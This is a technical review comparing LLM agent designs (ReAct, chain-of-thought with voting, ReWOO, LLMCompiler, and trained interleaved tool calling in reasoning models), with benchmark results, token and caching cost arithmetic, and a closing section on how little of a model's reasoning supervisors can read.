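Blocking repeated calls did not solve more tasks. Gumaan prevented the model from writing a failed call again, which cut exact repeats to 8% but left task success at 42%. Chen and colleagues had a program refuse repeated calls and return the earlier result with a warning. Qwen3-8B still proposed repeats in 71% of tasks, about as often as before, and still solved about 25%. Small models seem to loop mostly because they can't find the right call, and blocking the wrong one doesn't supply it. Chen and colleagues also trained two larger Qwen3 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters,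 to prefer the action that had ended a loop over the one that continued it. These models gained about seven points, so at that size looping itself seems to cause some failures.

### Switching methods

ReAct typically failed through bad reasoning and CoT through invented facts, so Yao and colleagues tried to use each method where the other was weak. They first strengthened CoT with majority voting, in which the model answers the question 21 times with some randomness and the program takes the most common answer. They then combined this with ReAct in two orders.

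- *ReAct first.* If ReAct gives no answer within its step limit, the program falls back on CoT with voting.
- *CoT first.* If fewer than half of the sampled answers agree, which suggests that the model doesn't know the facts, the program falls back on ReAct.

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| CoT with voting | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| ReAct first | **35.1** | 62.0 |
| CoT first | 34.2 | **64.6** |

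Combining ReAct with voting over sampled answers gave the best score on each test, but on HotpotQA voting alone came close. It scored 33.4 without any tools, and adding ReAct raised that by only 1.7 points, which is within the noise between two runs of the same method. On FEVER the best combination scored 4.2 points higher than voting alone, which is better evidence that looking things up and reasoning from memory complement each other. The combinations also needed only three to five sampled answers to match what voting achieved with 21.

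The ReAct-first score also gives an idea of how often ReAct stalled, because the fallback changes the outcome only on questions that ReAct left unanswered. If both scores rest on the same ReAct runs, the rise from 27.4 to 35.1 means that ReAct left at least 7.7% of all questions unanswered. If voting did as well on those questions as it did on average, the figure would be about 23%, or roughly a third of ReAct's failures. This is only an estimate, and it includes runs that used up their steps without looping.

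Neither combination makes the cycle more flexible. The one that starts with ReAct catches runs that never finish, but it can't catch a run that reasons badly and submits a wrong answer on time.

### Do newer agents still get stuck?

Elder, Murthi and colleagues (2025), in *Live API-Bench*, tested four models as ReAct agents with a limit of ten turns. The agents had to answer questions about real databases by calling tools. The researchers built three versions of the tasks. SLOT has seven general tools, such as filter and sort, and a typical question takes two or three calls in sequence. SEL is similar, but splits these tools into narrower ones, about 49 per question. REST has about 125 tools per question, and one correct call is enough.

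The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent got stuck repeating a step and the percentage in which it ran out of turns. A run can count toward both.

| Model | SLOT: stuck / out of turns | SEL: stuck / out of turns | REST: stuck / out of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60 / 27 | 27 / 40 | 2 / 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32 / 5 | 58 / 66 | 5 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 50 / 25 | 24 / 17 | 2 / 0 |
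| GPT-4o | 54 / 10 | 33 / 30 | 1 / 0 |

Agents often got stuck on tasks that needed a chain of dependent calls, and almost never on tasks that needed only one. They completed 5% to 17% of the tasks on SLOT and SEL, and 32% to 50% on REST. Not all of this is due to the cycle, because the chained tasks are harder and an agent that can't work out the next call has little to do except repeat itself. When Elder and colleagues had the same models write all their calls at once, without seeing any results, the models completed no more tasks on any version. GPT-4o completed 3% of SLOT tasks without feedback and 15% as a ReAct agent, even though the agent got stuck in more than half of its runs.

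Those models are now old. *TIDE* covers 17 models in five environments, many of them newer, and measures the share of an agent's actions that only repeat a cycle it has just completed without progress. The share never exceeded 1% for two Gemini 2.5 models and two DeepSeek models, but it reached 63% for Mistral-7B in FrozenLake. *TIDE* concludes that larger models loop less, and in WebShop the share fell from 37% for a small Qwen3 model to 6% for a larger one. In FrozenLake, though, the larger Qwen3 model looped slightly more (38% against 32%).

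Extra training in reasoning did not reliably help either. Loops made up 2.6% of Phi-4's WebShop actions, compared with 35.7% for its reasoning version. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites research that attributes some looping in reasoning models to avoidance of correct but harder actions.

Chen and colleagues used a much stricter test, counting even one repeated call with an identical result as a loop. Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 21% of its programming tasks when its full history was available, and in 34% when a program summarized older steps to save space. With summarization, the model failed in 48% of runs with a loop and 12% of runs without one. Hard tasks probably cause both loops and failures, so the gap overstates how much loops contribute to failure.

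*Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent ALFWorld results, from seven current models given ReAct prompts on 134 unseen games, the same number as in the 2022 experiment. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.5 and GLM-5.3 solved all of them. The weakest model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, solved 94%, compared with 71% for PaLM with its best set of prompts. The comparison somewhat favors the newer models, because the games now list the valid commands at each step and allow up to 100 actions. Even so, the ReAct cycle plainly doesn't trap a strong model in this game. But household chores are a weak test of the original complaint, which was about reasoning over several facts.

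Yu and colleagues also ran Jev, a fast model that picks an action from the list without writing any reasoning. Alone, it solved 77.6% of the games, and it often failed because it got stuck in loops. When they made it take its next-best action instead of repeating an action a third time in the same situation, it solved 88.8%. When they handed control to one of the seven reasoning models for two actions before returning it to Jev, the average success rate was 98.6%. About half of the improvement therefore came from breaking the repetition, and the rest from a better choice of what to do next. In this experiment, written reasoning between actions got the agent out of loops, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such reasoning causes them.

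## The case for planning before calling tools

ReAct makes a model read each result before it chooses the next action. In *ReWOO* ("reasoning without observation"), Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) argued that this is often unnecessary. A person who wants to know which of two actors is older can plan both searches and the comparison without seeing either birth date. Xu and colleagues called this ability "foreseeable reasoning" and proposed that models use it to write the whole plan before calling any tools. The method's main attraction was that it used fewer tokens than ReAct, which has the model reread a growing prompt at every step.

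### A plan with placeholders

ReWOO divides the work among three modules.

- The *Planner* is one call to a language model. It writes every step of the plan, each with a short description and a tool call, and gives each future result a label: #E1, #E2 and so on, where E stands for evidence.
- The *Worker* runs the tool calls in order. If a call contains a label, the program first replaces the label with the result stored under it.
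- The *Solver* is a final call to a language model. It reads the question, the plan and all the evidence once, then writes the answer. Xu and colleagues got better results when they told it to use the evidence "with caution".

The labels are placeholders for results that nobody has seen yet. One HotpotQA question asks who made the 1989 comic book whose film version featured the actor Jon Raymond Polito. The Planner's four steps, slightly shortened, were:

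1. `#E1 = Wikipedia[Jon Raymond Polito]`
2. `#E2 = LLM[Name of the 1989 comic book, given #E1]`
3. `#E3 = Wikipedia[#E2 film version]`
4. `#E4 = LLM[Who made #E2, given #E3]`

The LLM tool is a separate call to a language model, used here to pull a fact out of an earlier result. The plan's third step was a search for a film whose title the Planner did not have. When the program ran the plan, Wikipedia returned Polito's biography, and the LLM tool picked *The Rocketeer* from the films listed there. The program put that title into the third call, and the resulting article credited the character to the comic artist Dave Stevens. The Solver answered "Dave Stevens".

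A ReAct agent given the same question searched for Polito, then for *The Rocketeer*, and gave the same answer. That answer seems wrong, because the article in both transcripts dates Stevens's sale of the film rights to 1983, which doesn't fit a 1989 comic. Polito's biography also lists *The Crow*, which is based on a comic that James O'Barr first published in 1989. ReWOO went wrong in step two, where the LLM tool had only the biography and had to guess which film came from the right comic. ReAct made the same guess and had a chance to correct it when it read the article with the 1983 date, but it didn't reconsider.

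The Apple Remote question doesn't name the software it asks about, but a Planner could write a search for the placeholder #E2 and let the program fill in "Front Row" later. The difficulty would come in the next turn, where the ReAct agent had to change its plan, because a placeholder can't add a step that the Planner didn't write.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limit with an ALFWorld game in which the player must put a vase in a safe. A vase could be in any of 27 places in the room, so the Planner would have to write a plan that checks all of them, while a ReAct agent can stop at the first vase it finds.

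The Planner can also pass the wrong placeholder to a step. In a trivia run about a singer who died in a car accident, it looked up the singer's page and stored it as #E3. The next step was supposed to check the cause of death, but the Planner gave it #E2, which held only the singer's name. The LLM tool confirmed the accident from memory, without the page, and the answer was still right.

### Counting the repeated tokens

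Suppose a task takes $k$ steps. Let the instructions contain $C$ tokens, the exemplars $S$ and the question $Q$, and let step $j$ add $h_j$ tokens (a thought, an action and an observation) to the history.

ReAct's first call reads $C + S + Q$. The second reads all of that again plus step 1, the third reads it again plus steps 1 and 2, and so on. The model therefore reads step 1 in $k-1$ later calls, step 2 in $k-2$ later calls, and the last step in none. The total input is

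$$N_{\text{ReAct}} = k(C + S + Q) + \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} (k-j)\,h_j$$

ReWOO has one Planner call, which reads $C + S + Q$, and one Solver call, which reads its own instructions, the question and all the steps. If the Solver's instructions are about as long as the Planner's, and a line of plan with its evidence is about as long as a ReAct step, the total is

$$N_{\text{ReWOO}} = 2C + 2Q + S + \sum_{j=1}^{k} h_j$$

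A 5-step task might have 200 tokens of instructions, 700 of exemplars, 100 for the question and 200 per step. ReAct processes the fixed 1,000 tokens five times, for 5,000 tokens, and processes the earlier steps again at each new step, which adds 200 × (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 2,000. Its total is 7,000 input tokens. ReWOO's Planner processes 1,000 tokens and its Solver processes 1,300 (200 of instructions, 100 for the question and 1,000 for the five steps), for a total of 2,300.

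| Steps | ReAct input tokens | ReWOO input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 2,200 | 1,700 |
| 5 | 7,000 | 2,300 |
| 10 | 19,000 | 3,300 |

With a single step, planning first uses more tokens because it adds a call to the Solver. With more steps, ReAct's history term grows with the square of the number of steps, while ReWOO's total grows by 200 tokens per step.

The formula for ReWOO leaves out the Worker's model calls. The comic book plan used the LLM tool twice, so that run needed four model calls in all, while ReAct needed three. Most of ReWOO's calls are short, because the LLM tool doesn't need the exemplars or the full history. Xu and colleagues included the Worker's calls in their measured token counts.

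In the ReWOO paper's tests on HotpotQA, ReAct used an average of 9,795 tokens per question and ReWOO used 1,986. The ratio is almost five, compared with three in the worked example, partly because ReAct's exemplars are longer. They have to show the observations, which are often long Wikipedia passages, while ReWOO's show only plans.

### How caching changes the bill

Xu and colleagues made this calculation when providers charged full price for every token a model read, including tokens repeated from a recent call. Providers now offer prompt caching. When a prompt starts with the same tokens as a recent one, the provider reuses the stored computation for that part and charges much less for it.

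ReAct prompts suit prompt caching because each one is the previous prompt with text added at the end. On its recent models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal price to store tokens and usually a tenth of it to reuse them, and a prompt must have at least 1,024 tokens to qualify. In the worked example, the first ReAct prompt has only 1,000 tokens, so it is charged at the normal price. The second has 1,200 tokens, and storing them costs as much as 1,500 normal ones. The last three calls reuse 4,200 tokens for the price of 420 and store 600 new ones for the price of 750. In total, the prompts cost as much as 3,670 tokens at the normal price, down from 7,000.

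Caching doesn't lower the bill for a single ReWOO run here because the Planner and Solver prompts start with different instructions. ReWOO still pays for 2,300 tokens, and its advantage over ReAct shrinks from a factor of 3.0 to 1.6. Longer fixed prompts shrink it further: with 1,000 more tokens of exemplars, caching cuts ReAct's bill from 12,000 tokens to 4,420, while ReWOO pays for 3,300, a factor of only 1.3. The newest models have even larger discounts. OpenAI charges a twentieth of the normal price for reused tokens on GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists a rate of one fortieth for some Anthropic models.

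These discounts apply only to what the model reads. It writes at full price, and reasoning models can write a lot before each action. In *As Expected?*, Zhu, Che and colleagues (2026) compared ReAct on ALFWorld with an agent that writes up to five actions per call. The agent also predicts the result of each action, except those that only gather information, and plans again when a result doesn't match. Without caching, it cost 70% as much as ReAct with a small Qwen3.5 model and 59% as much with a larger one. Recalculating the same runs with cached prices lowered these figures to 65% and 53%, because caching made ReAct's input cheaper and its reasoning at every step became a larger share of the total cost. Writing several actions at once without checking the results was cheaper still, but scored five to ten points below ReAct on three benchmarks.

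Caching also doesn't reduce the number of waits. A five-step ReAct run still needs five model calls, and each has to finish before the next tool can start. In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) tested caching on research agents with a 10,000-token system prompt (the standing instructions). The best caching method for each of four models cut costs by 41% to 80%, but cut the time until the first token by only 6% to 31%. Caching doesn't speed up writing the thought and action that follow, so the whole wait fell by a smaller percentage.

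The savings from caching also depend on the agent's developers implementing it correctly. One changed character near the start of a prompt prevents the provider from reusing anything after it. *Silent and Costly* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied 120 caching faults that developers had fixed in ten popular open-source agents. In 108 of them, the agent produced no error but cost more, ran more slowly or reported its cache use wrongly. One open-source program put the current time, down to fractions of a second, at the top of its instructions, so it could never reuse a prompt. ReWOO's savings don't carry this risk because it sends the repeated text only once.

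### The results on gpt-3.5-turbo

Xu and colleagues tested ReWOO against ReAct, chain-of-thought prompting and direct prompting (just asking the question) on gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning. Because gpt-3.5-turbo is much weaker than current models, the scores are poor evidence of what ReWOO or ReAct can achieve now.

| Test | Direct | CoT | ReAct | ReWOO | ReAct tokens | ReWOO tokens |
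|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 37.8 | 41.6 | 40.8 | 42.4 | 9,795 | 1,986 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 80.6 | 78.6 | 59.4 | 66.6 | 4,213 | 1,341 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 26.8 | 67.4 | 62.0 | 62.4 | 1,874 | 1,089 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 64.6 | 56.0 | 64.6 | 66.6 | 1,686 | 1,287 |
| Physics questions | 52.8 | 62.2 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 2,163 | 1,226 |
| Sports statements | 68.0 | 53.3 | 58.6 | 61.3 | 1,720 | 854 |
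| 2023 State of the Union | 52.7 | 60.8 | 64.8 | 70.2 | 1,840 | 1,049 |

Xu and colleagues report an average token reduction of 64% over the six public tests. That figure is correct for the combined total, but HotpotQA accounts for almost half of ReAct's tokens. The reductions on individual tests range from 24% to 80% and average 51%.

The accuracy gain is smaller than the paper states. Xu and colleagues claim an "absolute accuracy gain of 4.4%" over the same six tests, but the differences in their table are 1.6, 7.2, 0.4, 2.0, 1.9 and 2.7 points, which average about 2.6. They seem to have reported a relative gain by mistake, since ReWOO's average accuracy of 60.9 is 4.5% higher than ReAct's 58.3. The same mistake appears in the State of the Union results, where they report a lead of 8% in absolute accuracy. The table shows a lead of 5.4 points, which is 8% of ReAct's score.

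Much of the remaining gain could be chance, although the 7.2-point lead on TriviaQA is too large for that. The physics test has 53 questions, so the 1.9-point lead there is one question. The 1.6-point lead on HotpotQA's 1,000 questions is also within the noise, and the winner depends on the scoring. ReAct led on exact match, 32.2 to 30.4, while ReWOO led by half a point on F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping text.

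But on TriviaQA, the model did best without tools. Direct prompting scored 80.6, 14 points above ReWOO and 21 above ReAct. On GSM8K, chain-of-thought prompting beat both tool-using methods by at least five points, and on the sports statements direct prompting beat both. ReWOO's clearest win over ReAct therefore came on a test where searching lowered accuracy, and it may have won because the search results hurt it less. The State of the Union questions are a better test of tool use because they require recent information that the model lacked. ReWOO led there too, by 5.4 points over ReAct and 9.4 over chain-of-thought prompting.

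Xu and colleagues also tested the effect of extra tools, starting with the two used for HotpotQA and adding others one at a time. Google search helped for a while, but performance generally fell for both methods as tools were added. Planning in advance did not prevent ReWOO from choosing tools badly. In 17 of the 20 questions examined that it answered correctly with two tools and wrongly with seven, it had misused a tool, for example by searching for a celebrity on Yelp, the restaurant review site.

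To find out why ReWOO did better than ReAct, the ReWOO paper examines 100 failed HotpotQA runs for each method and gives each run one or more labels. Misleading or off-topic reasoning appeared in 76 of the ReAct runs and 51 of the ReWOO runs. Another 18 ReAct runs hit the model's limit of 4,096 tokens, usually after too many steps, and no ReWOO run did. Typically one tool failed, the agent tried another that also failed, and then it went back to the first. Current models have far larger limits and would not run out of room so soon in such a loop. ReWOO had more failures that involved an unhelpful search (29 against 20) and more where the model drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence (11 against 3). Some of its plans also relied on information that the tools did not return. For example, a plan might look up a person on Wikipedia and then extract their age, when the retrieved text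 never mentions it.

### When every tool fails

In a separate test, Xu and colleagues made every tool return "No evidence found." ReAct's accuracy on HotpotQA fell 40.8 points to zero, while ReWOO's fell 29.2 points to 13.2. ReAct also used 851 more tokens per question than with working tools, while ReWOO used 111 fewer.

A fixed plan has an advantage when tools fail. A ReAct agent responds to an empty result by trying something else, so it can keep going even when every tool is broken. ReWOO works through its plan once and passes whatever it has to the Solver, which can still answer from memory. The trivia run about the singer shows a milder failure. Its first search, for "Melanie C", found no page, but the LLM tool in the next step identified who had featured on the song without it, and the rest of the plan went ahead.

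Xu and colleagues describe ReWOO as relatively robust on this evidence, but the same model scored 37.8 when asked the questions directly, so ReWOO with broken tools lost about two thirds of what the model could have answered without them. The test also counts lucky guesses as correct. A Solver with no evidence will sometimes guess right, but many users would prefer an agent that reports the failure. In practice, one tool usually breaks while the others work. An agent that notices the error could switch to a working tool, which a ReWOO plan can't do unless the Planner wrote a fallback.

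### A smaller Planner

Separating the plan from the results also makes planning easier to train. Records of ReAct runs are full of tool output, so a model trained on them may learn habits that suit only those tools, whereas a ReWOO plan contains no tool output.

Xu and colleagues had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write 4,000 plans for HotpotQA and TriviaQA training questions. They used the roughly 2,000 plans that led to correct answers to train a smaller model, Alpaca 7B, on a single consumer graphics card. Alpaca 7B has seven billion parameters and could already follow general instructions. As the Planner, the resulting model, Planner 7B, roughly matched GPT-3.5, which they describe as 25 times larger, on HotpotQA, TriviaQA and StrategyQA. It could also plan with Google search and a calculator given only their descriptions, though its training plans used only Wikipedia and the LLM tool.

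The small model replaced only the Planner, so this finding doesn't extend to the other parts. Alpaca 7B was already competitive before the extra training, although the training improved accuracy overall. This suggests that a plan may not need to be very good on these tests. Many HotpotQA plans amount to looking up two things and comparing them, and TriviaQA needed no tools. The experiment suggests that a small model can learn to write short plans of a familiar type, which could still save a lot of money in a system that answers many similar questions.

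### Running independent calls in parallel

ReWOO's Worker runs the steps one after another. *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2023) borrows an idea from compilers, which translate code for a processor and look for instructions that can run at the same time. Its system, LLMCompiler, has a planner that writes placeholders as ReWOO's does ($1, $2 and so on), and the system uses them to work out which calls depend on which.

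One of their example questions is how much Microsoft's market value would have to rise to exceed Apple's. The planner writes a search for each company as tasks $1 and $2, and a calculation on both results as task $3. Neither search contains a placeholder for another task's result, so the program starts both immediately. Once both values arrive, it substitutes them into the calculation and runs it. The program can even start the first search while the planner is still writing the later tasks. After the calls finish, the model reads the results and either answers or has the planner write a new plan. ReWOO cannot replan. *Profile-Then-Reason* (Enabe, 2026) allows limited replanning, with at most one repair and three model calls in total.

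Kim and colleagues tested LLMCompiler on HotpotQA questions that compare two things and so suit parallel searches. With gpt-3.5-turbo, it averaged 3.95 seconds per question, compared with 7.12 for ReAct, and cost less than a third as much. Accuracy was about the same: 62.0% for LLMCompiler and 62.5% for a ReAct prompt that they had adjusted to discourage repeated searches and premature answers. On a film recommendation task with eight independent searches, LLMCompiler was 3.7 times faster than ReAct and more accurate (77.1% versus 72.5%).

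A large part of the speed comes from the parallel calls, which don't require a complete plan. OpenAI introduced its own parallel function calling at about the same time. The model requests several calls in one turn and waits for all the results. This drops ReAct's rule of one action per turn, but the model still reads the results before choosing its next calls. On the film task, OpenAI's method took 7.4 seconds, compared with 5.5 for LLMCompiler, and was 77.0% accurate, so it gave most of the speedup and all of the accuracy gain. A full plan helps more when calls depend on each other. For a question that needs searches, then sums, then a comparison, OpenAI's method requires a model call for each round of tools, while LLMCompiler plans all the rounds at once.

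In WebShop, the extra calls improved the result but took more time. LLMCompiler opened all ten products that a search returned and compared them. With GPT-4, it succeeded on 55.6% of the tasks, against 35.2% for ReAct. It took 27 seconds per task, compared with 20 for ReAct. Kim and colleagues observed that the ReAct agent tended to buy before it had seen enough, which is another case of early commitment. LLMCompiler addressed this by gathering more information before choosing.

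NVIDIA's *ReWOO Agent* is a ready-made version of ReWOO, but the placeholder idea has spread furthest as ordinary code. In programmatic tool calling, which Anthropic released in November 2025, the model writes a short Python program that calls the tools and stores their results in variables. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of finding which team members overspent their travel budgets. With ordinary tool calls, the model would request the expenses of 20 people and read more than 2,000 entries. With programmatic tool calling, it writes a loop that fetches the expenses and compares each total with the person's limit, and it reads only the names of the two or three people who overspent. Average token use on complex research tasks fell by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297, and accuracy on an internal information retrieval test rose from 25.6%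 to 28.5%.

A Python variable can do more than #E1 because the program can test it. The model can write a loop that opens each drawer until one contains a vase, which avoids the problem Xu and colleagues described in ALFWorld. The model still has to anticipate each kind of result the program will get. Anthropic doesn't recommend the method for tasks where the model should reason about every intermediate result.

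## The case for training interleaving into the model

Some tasks require a model to reason about every intermediate result. ReAct elicits that reasoning with exemplars and labels in the prompt. Training the model to reason between tool calls would keep the interleaving without the need for a template. The earliest evidence for this approach comes from the ReAct paper.

### Fine-tuning on ReAct's own runs

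Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Yao and colleagues tried it because complex tasks need more demonstrations than a prompt has room for. Writing thousands of thoughts and actions by hand would have taken too much work, so they used ReAct itself to generate the training data. They collected 3,000 trajectories that ended in a correct answer and trained two smaller PaLM models, with 8 and 62 billion parameters, to produce the whole trajectory from the question. They did the same with outputs from plain prompting, chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting and action-only prompting.

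When Yao and colleagues only prompted the 8B and 62B models on HotpotQA, ReAct did worst of the four methods at both sizes. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning both reasoning and acting from a few examples. After fine-tuning, ReAct did best. The 8B model fine-tuned with ReAct beat every method prompted on the 62B model, and the 62B model fine-tuned with ReAct beat every method prompted on the 540B model, though the prompted model was about eight times larger in each case.

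Part of ReAct's lead came simply from learning to use Wikipedia. Fine-tuned CoT and plain prompting did much worse than the two methods with tools, and Yao and colleagues suggested that training on those two formats taught the models to memorize facts, some of them invented. The hand-labeled runs make this plausible. If the training data contained invented material as often as the correct answers in those runs did, about 420 of the 3,000 CoT examples would have included something invented, compared with 180 of the ReAct examples.

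ReAct also beat the action-only method, which is better evidence for interleaving because both methods learned to look things up. But the experiment covered only one benchmark, and the training examples used the same kind of question as the test. It shows that small models can learn to interleave on a task they have practised, but not that the skill carries over to other tools. Yao and colleagues thought that more human-written examples, training on many tasks and reinforcement learning would improve the method further, and the large developers have since trained models for tool use on a much larger scale.

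### Native tool calling and reasoning models

With native tool calling, the developer sends the model a list of tools instead of writing a template. Each tool has a name, a description and a schema that defines the inputs it accepts. OpenAI inserts these definitions into the prompt in a syntax it used in training. The model returns each call separately from its ordinary text, with an ID that the program attaches to the result. One response can hold no calls, one call or several. This format removes both ReAct's labels and its rule of one action per turn.

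With native function calling, the model still writes its call as text in a fixed pattern. Alibaba's Qwen team describes function calling as essentially prompt engineering, or else a template that the model has internalized. On this account, a native call and a ReAct action differ mainly in how much training the model has had on the pattern.

Native calling doesn't by itself supply reasoning between calls. In *τ-bench*, the strongest models of 2024 did better with native calls than with ReAct, and a function for writing thoughts didn't help them. Reasoning models supply the missing reasoning. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini, released in 2025, to use tools within that chain. These models can reason, call a tool, read the result and continue reasoning without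 being told to. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this interleaved thinking.

### One question, step by step

Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* gives an example in which a user asks for the total revenue from 150 units at $50 each, and how it compares with average monthly revenue.

1. The program sends Claude the question and the definitions of two tools, a calculator and a database query.
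2. The model reasons that it should multiply 150 by 50 first, and requests the calculator.
3. The program runs the calculator and gets 7,500. It sends back the question, the model's reasoning and call exactly as it received them, and the result.
4. The model reasons that it should now look up the average, and requests the database query.
5. The program returns the average, $5,200, along with everything that came before.
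6. The model reasons that $7,500 is 44% above $5,200, and answers.

A model trained to interleave reasoning and action follows the same order as in ReAct, with a thought, then an action, then an observation. The model writes the reasoning in both cases, but the trained model does so without being prompted by exemplars or labels.

Anthropic also shows the same run without interleaving. The model reasons once, before the first call, then queries the database and answers without reasoning again, yet its calls and answer are identical. Both lookups are clear from the question, and neither depends on the other's result, so a planner could have written both calls in advance. The example illustrates the mechanism well but doesn't show why it is useful. The Apple Remote question, where the first search supplies the name for the second, would have made a better case for interleaving.

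A ReAct program pastes each thought into the next prompt as plain text. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude's reasoning instead comes back in a block that contains a readable summary, written by a different model, and a signature, which is an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The program's developer can't read the signature, but when the program sends the block back with the tool result, Anthropic decrypts it and puts the original reasoning into the prompt.

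According to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025), OpenAI can store the reasoning on its own servers, so that the program returns only an ID, or give the program an encrypted copy. Google's *Thought signatures* describes a similar encrypted field for Gemini. With Gemini 3, a function-calling request that omits this signature fails with an error. Qwen3, an open model that people can run themselves, writes its reasoning as ordinary text between two markers.

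Like the 2022 exemplars, models from different developers vary in whether they reason before every tool call. OpenAI states that o3 and o4-mini reason before they call tools, which resembles ReAct's dense thoughts. Qwen's own platform also returns reasoning before each tool call when thinking is on. Claude reasons more sparsely. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the first request after a new user message typically carries most of the reasoning, and later requests that only process tool results can skip it, even at the highest effort setting. The reasoning per request also tends to shrink as a conversation gets longer.

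### The value of returning earlier reasoning

In OpenAI's one published measurement, returning the earlier reasoning to the model improved SWE-bench results by about 3% with the same prompt and setup. OpenAI doesn't state which model it tested, how many runs it made, or whether the 3% is a relative gain or percentage points. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, three percentage points would be 15 tasks, too few to confirm an improvement from a single pair of runs.

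The 3% figure also estimates only the benefit of letting the model see the reasoning behind its previous calls, because that was the only difference between the two conditions. The model could reason before each call in both, so the comparison doesn't measure the value of reasoning between calls, which could be much larger or smaller.

OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* explains that a model that loses its reasoning at a function call has to start reasoning again when the result arrives, which uses more tokens. Chat Completions, OpenAI's older interface, never gives the model its earlier reasoning, and OpenAI reports slightly worse performance there on complex tasks with many function calls. Anthropic also warns that dropping the reasoning blocks can significantly increase output tokens. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* says the strict check on Gemini 3 is meant to improve function calling,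 but gives no figure.

The cost savings may matter more than the accuracy gain. When OpenAI moved its tests from the older interface to the Responses API, which can keep the model's reasoning, cache use rose from 40% to 80%. Cached input tokens for o4-mini cost 75% less than uncached ones. If the 40% and 80% are shares of all input tokens, the average input token price fell from 70% of full price to 40%, cutting the input bill by 43%.

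### What developers advise

A ReAct prompt includes examples and instructs the model to write out its thoughts. OpenAI now advises caution about both. Its guide for o3 and o4-mini advises developers not to ask for more planning before each function call, because the models already reason at that point and the request "may actually hurt the performance". Its current guide to function calling, with sample code for GPT-6 Astra, adds that examples may hurt the performance of reasoning models. The o3 guide is less strict about examples, and recommends them when a model struggles to fill in a tool's inputs correctly.

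OpenAI gives no measurements for these warnings. The o3 guide does report that a different change, putting the important rules first in a text-search tool's description instead of a long general introduction, raised the accuracy of tool calls by 6%. The warnings may well be right, but developers who want to know how much a thought template hurts performance on a current model will have to test it.

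OpenAI recommends writing out the order of tool calls where mistakes are likely. Its example is a refund: confirm that the order arrived, check the policy, create the refund, then notify the customer. So the developer may still supply a plan and leave the reasoning to the model.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* tells developers to remove instructions to show reasoning from their old prompts. A safety classifier can decline a request that asks the model to reproduce its reasoning in its response. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists typical causes, including a scratchpad that the model fills in before it answers, a reasoning field in a tool's input, and a running log of the model's reasoning. A ReAct prompt closely fits this description because it requires a written thought in a fixed format before each action. A think tool also fits closely. Anthropic charges for these refusals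 even if the model produced no output.

This rule is poor evidence that written thoughts make an agent worse, because it seems to be aimed mostly at distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's reasoning without permission. But it does mean that a 2022-style prompt may now fail on some of the strongest models.

Prompts can still affect how much a model reasons. Anthropic suggests adding a line that asks Claude to think carefully when a task has many steps, but recommends trying its effort settings first. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* describes a model that sometimes makes one call per turn in coding tasks when it could make several at once. The suggested fix is to add a sentence after each batch of results that begins "First privately list what you need next" and then asks the model to request every independent item together. A trained model can therefore fall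 into ReAct's one-action pattern without a template, and a short request for planning can correct this.

### Stop words inside the reasoning

The ReAct script stops the model when it writes "Observation 1:", which works only if the model finishes its action before writing that string. A reasoning model first writes a long private chain of thought, and may well mention the format there, for instance to note that an observation will follow. The script then cuts the model off before it reaches an action, so there is nothing to run, or the script may pick up a command that the chain of thought mentioned only as an option.

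Qwen advises against using tool templates that rely on stop words, such as ReAct, with reasoning models like Qwen3, because the model may write the stop words in its thoughts. Qwen doesn't report how often this happens. A program could avoid the failure by ignoring stop words until the reasoning ends, so the problem is how the usual template detects the end of a step, not interleaving itself.

Qwen's *Function Calling* says the team trained Qwen2 on two tool formats, one of its own design and one based on ReAct. For Qwen3, it recommends a different format, named after the Hermes models.

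### What users can read and change

The strongest objection to trained interleaving comes from the people who supervise the model, because they can't read all of its reasoning. In 2022, Yao and colleagues could print every thought for readers to judge. In a run from OpenAI's *Handling Function Calls with Reasoning Models* (2025), o4-mini makes 18 tool calls to look up Olympic host cities. The user gets a summary of only one of its 19 reasoning steps, because OpenAI writes a summary only when there is enough reasoning to summarize.

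When a summary does appear, it can make the cause of an error as easy to find as it is in a ReAct trajectory. In another run in the same guide, o4-mini had to consider the cities that hosted the summer Games in the previous 20 years. The final answer omits Paris, which hosted in 2024, and the summary shows o4-mini leaving it out on the mistaken grounds that it had not hosted yet.

Claude users may see even less. On its newest models, Anthropic returns reasoning blocks with no readable text unless the developer asks for summaries, and it never returns the raw reasoning. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the saved logs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to read the model's reasoning and finding only a 600-character signature.

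Several recent Claude models also write progress updates, short notes between tool calls on what they have found and what they will do next. To an observer, these look much like ReAct's thoughts, but Anthropic treats them as messages to the user, separate from the reasoning, and the model can skip any of them. Fable 5.1 writes fewer of them in long chains of calls, where a supervisor probably needs them most, and Anthropic acknowledges that users see no updates for minutes at a time.

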